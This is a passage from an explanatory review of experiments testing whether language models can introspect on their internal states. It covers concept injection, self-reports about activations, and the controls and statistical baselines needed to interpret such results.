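Counting unreadable answers left this estimate almost unchanged at 0.653, although it had reversed the sign of Ferrara's main estimate. But in a validation run with 24 pairs from the same model, Ferrara found that the calibration of the model's reports was unrelated to whether there had been an alteration. That run was too small to contradict the later result. The study's larger data set, with 384 questions, would be a much better test.

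Given the 24 questions, the Qwen and GLM results are both better described as suggestive. Ferrara describes only the GLM result that way and regards the Qwen result as established. If the Qwen result holds up, it would show that some information about the alteration reaches the model's output, but not that the model recognises the alteration, because any disturbance might lower its confidence and the comparison includes only altered and control trials.

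### Calibration from knowing which questions are hard

A model can be well calibrated without any access to its internal state. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it has learned to recognise hard questions from their wording, it can state 90% confidence for the easy ones and 30% for the hard ones. Its calibration is then perfect, and the AUROC of its confidence is 0.81, within the range Cacioli measured. An outside reader who knew the same two success rates could give the same ratings.

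Habits in the model's answers can have a similar effect. In the invented study, the precision of the answers ranged from 35% for "ocean" to 57% for "justice" and "anger". A model that had learned these rates could state the matching rate as its confidence after each answer, and it would be perfectly calibrated on these data, with an AUROC of 0.61. It would need to know only which answer it had just given, and nothing else about its internal state on that trial.

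To separate these explanations from access to an internal state, researchers can sample many answers to the same question and compare them. If the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the question's difficulty can't explain higher confidence in the right answers, because the difficulty is the same each time. The wording of the answers might still explain it, so a fair comparison would also include an outside reader who sees the question and answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Ferrara's design already deals with question difficulty, because each question appears both with and without an alteration.

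## Moving from an above-chance score to a claim about internal states

An above-chance score shows that a model's answers are related to the labels, but this can happen without the model having access to an internal state.

Suppose the researchers in the invented study repeat their 40 trials with the same injections, but ask the model to pick any word from the list of four instead of asking which concept they injected. It picks the injected concept 17 times, compared with 18 when they asked about the injection. If the answers are independent, both scores are significantly above the 10 that guessing would produce on average. But the new question doesn't mention internal states, so the injection may just push the model towards the injected word. A better test is the difference between the two scores, which is 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The study therefore provides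 no evidence that the model reported the injection, although it is too small to rule this out.

Other explanations need their own comparisons:

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it | Difference to report |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains cues to the label | Give the same input to a classifier or another model that can't see the later activations | Model's accuracy minus the outsider's |
| The injection makes "yes" more likely | Inject the same vectors while asking similar questions whose answer is "no" | Rise in "yes" for the detection question minus the rise for the others |
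| The model reacts to anything unusual | Use random vectors, or a prompt that suggests the concept without an injection | Claims of injection on injected trials minus claims on the other unusual trials |
| The model infers the answer from its own output | Show the transcript to an outside reader | Model's accuracy minus the reader's |
| The injection pushes the model towards the concept's name | Ask for any word under the same injection | Share of correct names minus share of matching words |

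As in any comparison of two scores, each difference needs its own interval or, if both scores come from the same questions, McNemar's test.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model inferred its temperature setting from its own output. An earlier study had found that a language model could identify this setting after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues (2025) then showed that its reports followed the style of the sentence. It generally reported a high temperature after being asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model could infer the temperature just as accurately by reading the same prompt and sentence.

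### Labels that the input gives away

Ji-An et al. and Steinmetz Yalon et al. asked models to predict labels computed from their own activations. But a model computes its activations from the text, so the text alone may be enough to predict the labels. Singh et al. argue that evidence of introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model's report depends on its internal states beyond what the input provides.

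Anyone with a copy of the model could compute the activations from the text, so a study with an input-only baseline has to specify what the outsider can do. Singh and colleagues used a linear classifier that received only the embeddings of the individual words. Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which requires the model to be more reliable than any outside process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

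For the labels from Ji-An and colleagues' main axes of variation, Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each description and trained the classifier on 100 to 400 labelled examples, as many as the model saw in its prompt. The classifier matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. These results are averages over all layers, so they don't show whether the model outperformed the classifier at particular layers.

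The labels from Ji-An and colleagues' probe needed a different control. The probe had learned to separate ethical violations from harmless actions, so a model could predict the probe's output just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, which gave it an arbitrary direction unrelated to ethics. The probe's new labels still came from the model's activations, but the model's accuracy in predicting them fell to near the majority-class baseline.

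The drop shows that ethical content could account for the original result. It is weaker evidence that the model has no access to its activations, because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from a few hundred examples even with full access. Suppose a simple classifier reads 4,096 independent activations directly, learns from 400 labelled examples, and uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. It would be right only about 58% of the time, or about 82% if the activations behaved like 100 independent ones. Training such a classifier on the real activations would show how much accuracy to expect from a model that could read them.

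### Two names are enough to predict the belief labels

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a fact, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The correct answer is Paris. To measure the strength of each belief, they copied activations from the model's response into another prompt and counted how often the continuation mentioned Paris or London. They sorted each measure into three bins, and the model had to predict the correct bin.

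Singh and colleagues gave their classifier the embeddings of just two names, either the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London) or the true and false answers (Paris and London). It saw nothing else in the prompt. These are the results on test sets with equal numbers from each bin, where chance is 33%:

| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
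|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, true answer | 47% ± 3 | 49% ± 3.4 | 50% ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3-70B, false answer | 39% ± 3 | 51% ± 3.2 | 54% ± 2 |
| Gemma 3-27B, true answer | 45% ± 2 | 53% ± 3 | 52% ± 2 |
| Gemma 3-27B, false answer | 41% ± 4 | 50% ± 2 | 48% ± 1 |

The classifiers score higher in all eight comparisons. In the main text, Singh and colleagues instead report test results with the natural mix of bins, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. With that mix, Llama's accuracy for the false answer is 54%, only 1 to 3 points below the classifiers, but it falls to 39% with equal bins. The equal-bin results are a fairer comparison and stronger evidence for their argument.

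In each row, the classifiers' ± values are standard deviations over 15 random divisions of the 900 examples into training and test sets, while the models' are standard deviations over repeated generations with the same 30 labelled examples in the prompt. The models' values therefore leave out the effect of choosing different examples. Neither is a standard error for the difference between the model and the classifier. Even if both had answered all 900 questions, an unpaired difference near 50% accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The gap of 2 or 3 points for Llama's true answers could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps of 12 and 15 points for its false answers are much too large to be.

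The classifiers also learned from more examples than the models saw, 450 (with some repeated to balance the bins) compared with 30. Two names still contain enough information to reach the models' scores, but we don't know whether an outsider could learn to use that information from 30 examples. The comparison with Ji-An and colleagues' labels is fairer because the numbers of examples match. For the belief labels, a fairer outsider would be a different language model given the two names and the same 30 examples.

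Equal accuracy also doesn't show that a model and a classifier use the same information, since they may be right on different questions. If both answered the same questions, researchers could group the questions by the classifier's prediction and shuffle the labels within each group. If the model's real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, its answers contain information that the classifier missed.

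Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer. The model then predicted a stronger false belief and a weaker true one, which they took as evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues object that the model might be predicting the labels from the names, in which case changing its representation of one name would also change the prediction.

### When the prompt suggests the concept

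Concept injection avoids the problem of input cues because the text is the same with and without an injection. Instead, Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. They added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, with no injection but a block of text that urged the model to talk about a concept ("You are obsessed with" the concept, and so on). They used 32 concepts. When the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection", three of the models claimed an injection this often:

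| Model | Control trials | Injected trials | Suggestive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often after the suggestive prompt as after a real injection. With only the control and injected trials, it would seem to detect some injections without any false positives. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which detected injections most clearly in this study, also labelled suggestive prompts as injections.

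With only two answers available, this isn't clearly a mistake, because the model has just read that a researcher can put thoughts into its mind and the prompt contains an obvious attempt to do that. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

With a different wording of the three-answer question, Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better:

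| Trial | Answer: nothing | Answer: injection | Answer: prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Suggestive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model split injected trials almost evenly between the two kinds of intervention. But its balanced accuracy is 45%, compared with 33% for guessing, and it answered "injection" 23 percentage points more often on injected trials than after a suggestive prompt. That difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, based on the spread across the 32 concepts. The model can't reliably tell the two interventions apart, but its answers contain some information about which one occurred.

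A general reaction to anything unusual could still produce the difference. The model reported some kind of intervention on 78% of injected trials but only 45% of trials with a suggestive prompt, so the injections may have been stronger disturbances. A better test would adjust the two interventions until the model reported an intervention equally often for each, then compare which kind it reported.

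The choice of layer may matter too. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength that gave each model its best accuracy, which makes a failure more convincing. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best layer was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early passes through nearly the whole network, much as a change in the text would, so it may be harder to distinguish from text than a later injection. Lindsey's method worked best on Opus 4.1 when the injection was two-thirds of the way through the network.

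### Detecting an injection without recognising the concept

Lederman and Mahowald measured how often models claimed to detect an injection. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen did so in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model had any false positives, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, their true false-positive rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8%. The highest detection rates are far above those limits, but the lowest are below them, so there are too few control trials to show that the models detected anything at the layers with the lowest rates.

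Lederman and Mahowald also repeated Lindsey's control for a general bias towards "yes", asking 20 unrelated questions 750 times each. Most of the questions got almost no "yes" answers. The main exceptions were questions that the model already answered wrongly without an injection and, for Qwen, a question about whether it had a special interest in fruits, to which "yes" answers rose to 22.7%.

They found many more false claims when the questions resembled the injection question. In one test, they told Qwen that a researcher could give it the feeling of having hands on half the trials. At a setting where detection was high, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent responses. The detection rate was higher than either figure, but much of the apparent detection at that setting may be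 a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. This problem would not show up in a comparison with ordinary controls that had zero false positives.

At many layers, Qwen was also as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald focused on layers where the two rates differed and took the difference as evidence of direct access. They later noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its detection rate at the early layers was also low. They withdrew their interpretation because the original comparison had changed both the subject of the question and the length of the prompt.

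"Apple" made up most of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In both models, wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, correct names appear because the injection continues while the model writes and eventually pushes the model towards the injected word.

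Part of the argument from wrong guesses is circular, because the lenient grader counted only clearly unrelated guesses as wrong. If a model had a vague sense of the concept and answered "weather" for "lightning", the grader would not have counted that answer as wrong. The preference for "apple" is still real. But a fair test of whether guesses are related to the injected concept would include all guesses, and compare their similarity to that concept with their similarity to concepts from other trials.

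Three further experiments don't depend on that classification alone:

- When the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the injected concept, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points in Qwen, while detection rose by at most 11.4. There were still no false positives on control trials.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections at later layers.
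- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response on average. Correct names took longer, from about 15 words at layer 20 to 43 at layer 35.

These results are good evidence that detection and naming are partly separate, but they don't rule out some recognition of content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before asking their Qwen model about it, and the model could still pick the concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may have made the model more likely to choose the concept's name without recognising it as injected. Asking the model to pick any word from the same list would help to settle this.

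### Finding the position of an injection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the concept's name can't be the answer. The prompt lists ten words or word fragments, and the researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the position of the injection or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the response, so the model can't infer the answer from anything it has written.

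With the positions numbered in order, Qwen3-4B identified the right one on 48% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B on 72% and Gemma-3-12B on 84%. Uniform guessing over the ten positions would give 10%. The false positive rate varied with the labels. When the numbers were in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. Each of these control percentages comes from 30 prompts, so Qwen's 97% correct "none" answers with ordered numbers means 29 out of 30, with a 95% interval of 83% to 99%.

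The models located random vectors of the same size on 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and reported a position no more often than they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not merely to a disturbance.

But the comparison favours the concept vectors. The researchers had screened a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best, and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. They didn't screen the 600 random vectors. Screening probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Gemma, which located essentially none of the random vectors, but it does mean that the reported accuracies don't apply to concepts in general. The control also tests only random noise, and a model might ignore noise but react to any meaningful content that is out of place.

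The study's main contribution is evidence about how the model produces its report. Zou and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They found 32 "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports an injection, and one or two "router" heads, depending on the model, that affect which position it reports. Resetting the gate heads to the values they have without an injection suppressed reports, even when the router heads still carried information about the position. When the researchers gave the two sets values from injections at different positions, the models reported the position matching the router heads' values on 38% to 40% of trials and the position matching the gate heads' values on 3% to 5%.

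### Trying to control a hidden score

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can change an internal state that an outsider can't identify from the text. They define a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who knows only the model's input and output can't reliably do so. Their model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score from a probe on its activations, such as one for positive sentiment. Its goal was to raise the score, but it wasn't told what the score measured.

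The probe's output for positive sentiment rose in all three conditions, whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random, so comparing the first turn with the last would have suggested control where there was none. Aoki and colleagues instead compared the final turns of sessions that rewarded opposite directions. They ran 120 tests across models, data sets, layers and two measures, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 tests, but 24 of these were for sentiment, and all the effects were smaller than half a standard deviation.

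With that many significant results after correction, chance is not a good explanation. But the scores may have affected the probe's readings. If a sentence starts out slightly positive, rewarding positive sentiment produces higher scores than rewarding negative sentiment, and a series of high scores may read like praise. This could make the activations more positive even if the model made no attempt to control them, and might help explain why the effect was most common for sentiment. Researchers could test this by replaying the scores from one session in another, where they no longer depend on the model's activations.

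Aoki and colleagues describe success on their task as sufficient but not necessary evidence of control through privileged access. A model that fails may still have this ability in other settings.

### What counts as introspection

Likewise, if an input-only baseline matches the model, the task is uninformative, and the model may still have the ability. Singh and colleagues agree that their results don't rule out a better version of either self-report task. They describe one study, by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose labels outsiders could not guess. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a flat. The models' descriptions of their own preferences correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the untrained versions.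 But training may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could recall without observing a decision as it happened.

Lindsey defends a functional definition of introspective awareness with four criteria. The model's description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", rather than from an impulse to say "love". Injection is a good test of causal dependence because the researcher changes the state without changing the text. The unrelated questions control for a general shift towards "yes". Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

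Another of Lindsey's experiments separates evidence inside the model from evidence in the transcript. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, the model later described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases. The vector may have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, but the model's answer must have depended on something besides the text.

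The disagreement about anomaly detection is partly about this definition. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if it meets the functional criteria. They see the separate gate heads as evidence that a model doesn't convert the change directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues use a narrower definition, the capacity to represent one's own states as such. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Such a rule could be perfectly accurate and causally grounded without representing anything about the system's own processing. They don't claim that the studies they criticise set out to prove this stronger kind of introspection.

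*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a creature trained to call out when it sees red. Its calls may depend on the red apple in front of it or on a representation of its own experience, and it may be impossible to tell which from its behaviour. According to the post, a model that learned one introspective task would not necessarily be good at others, so a few successful tests are weak evidence of a general ability. A study can't settle either question with accuracy alone, however many trials it has.

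### Matching the claim to the evidence

It helps to separate four claims about an internal state, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Decodable: an outsider can recover the state from the activations | A probe predicts it on new cases; to credit the model's computation, the probe must also beat input-only and random-network baselines |
| Used: the state affects what the model does | Changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way, and matched changes elsewhere do not |
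| Reported: the model's answers about the state depend on it | Answers follow the state when the text is held constant, by more than they follow the comparisons for "yes" bias, unusual inputs and pushes towards a word |
| Monitored: the model represents the state as its own | Internal evidence separates a representation of the state from the simpler cues that usually accompany it |

Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next. Ferrara's probes could decode alterations that the models' answers didn't report. The invented study shows that an injection affects the model's choice of word, which is evidence that the model uses what was injected. But the model chose the injected word about as often when nobody asked about the injection, so the study doesn't show that the model was reporting anything.

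Monitoring is the hardest claim to test. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal feature that responds to different kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as determining when to hedge an answer. Researchers would then have to test whether the feature responds to the abnormal processing itself or to something that usually accompanies it. For instance, if injections normally make activations larger, researchers could enlarge the activations without an injection, and inject a concept without enlarging them. If the feature followed the injection rather than the size of the activations in both tests, that would be better evidence of monitoring, though Singh and colleagues caution that even this would not be conclusive.
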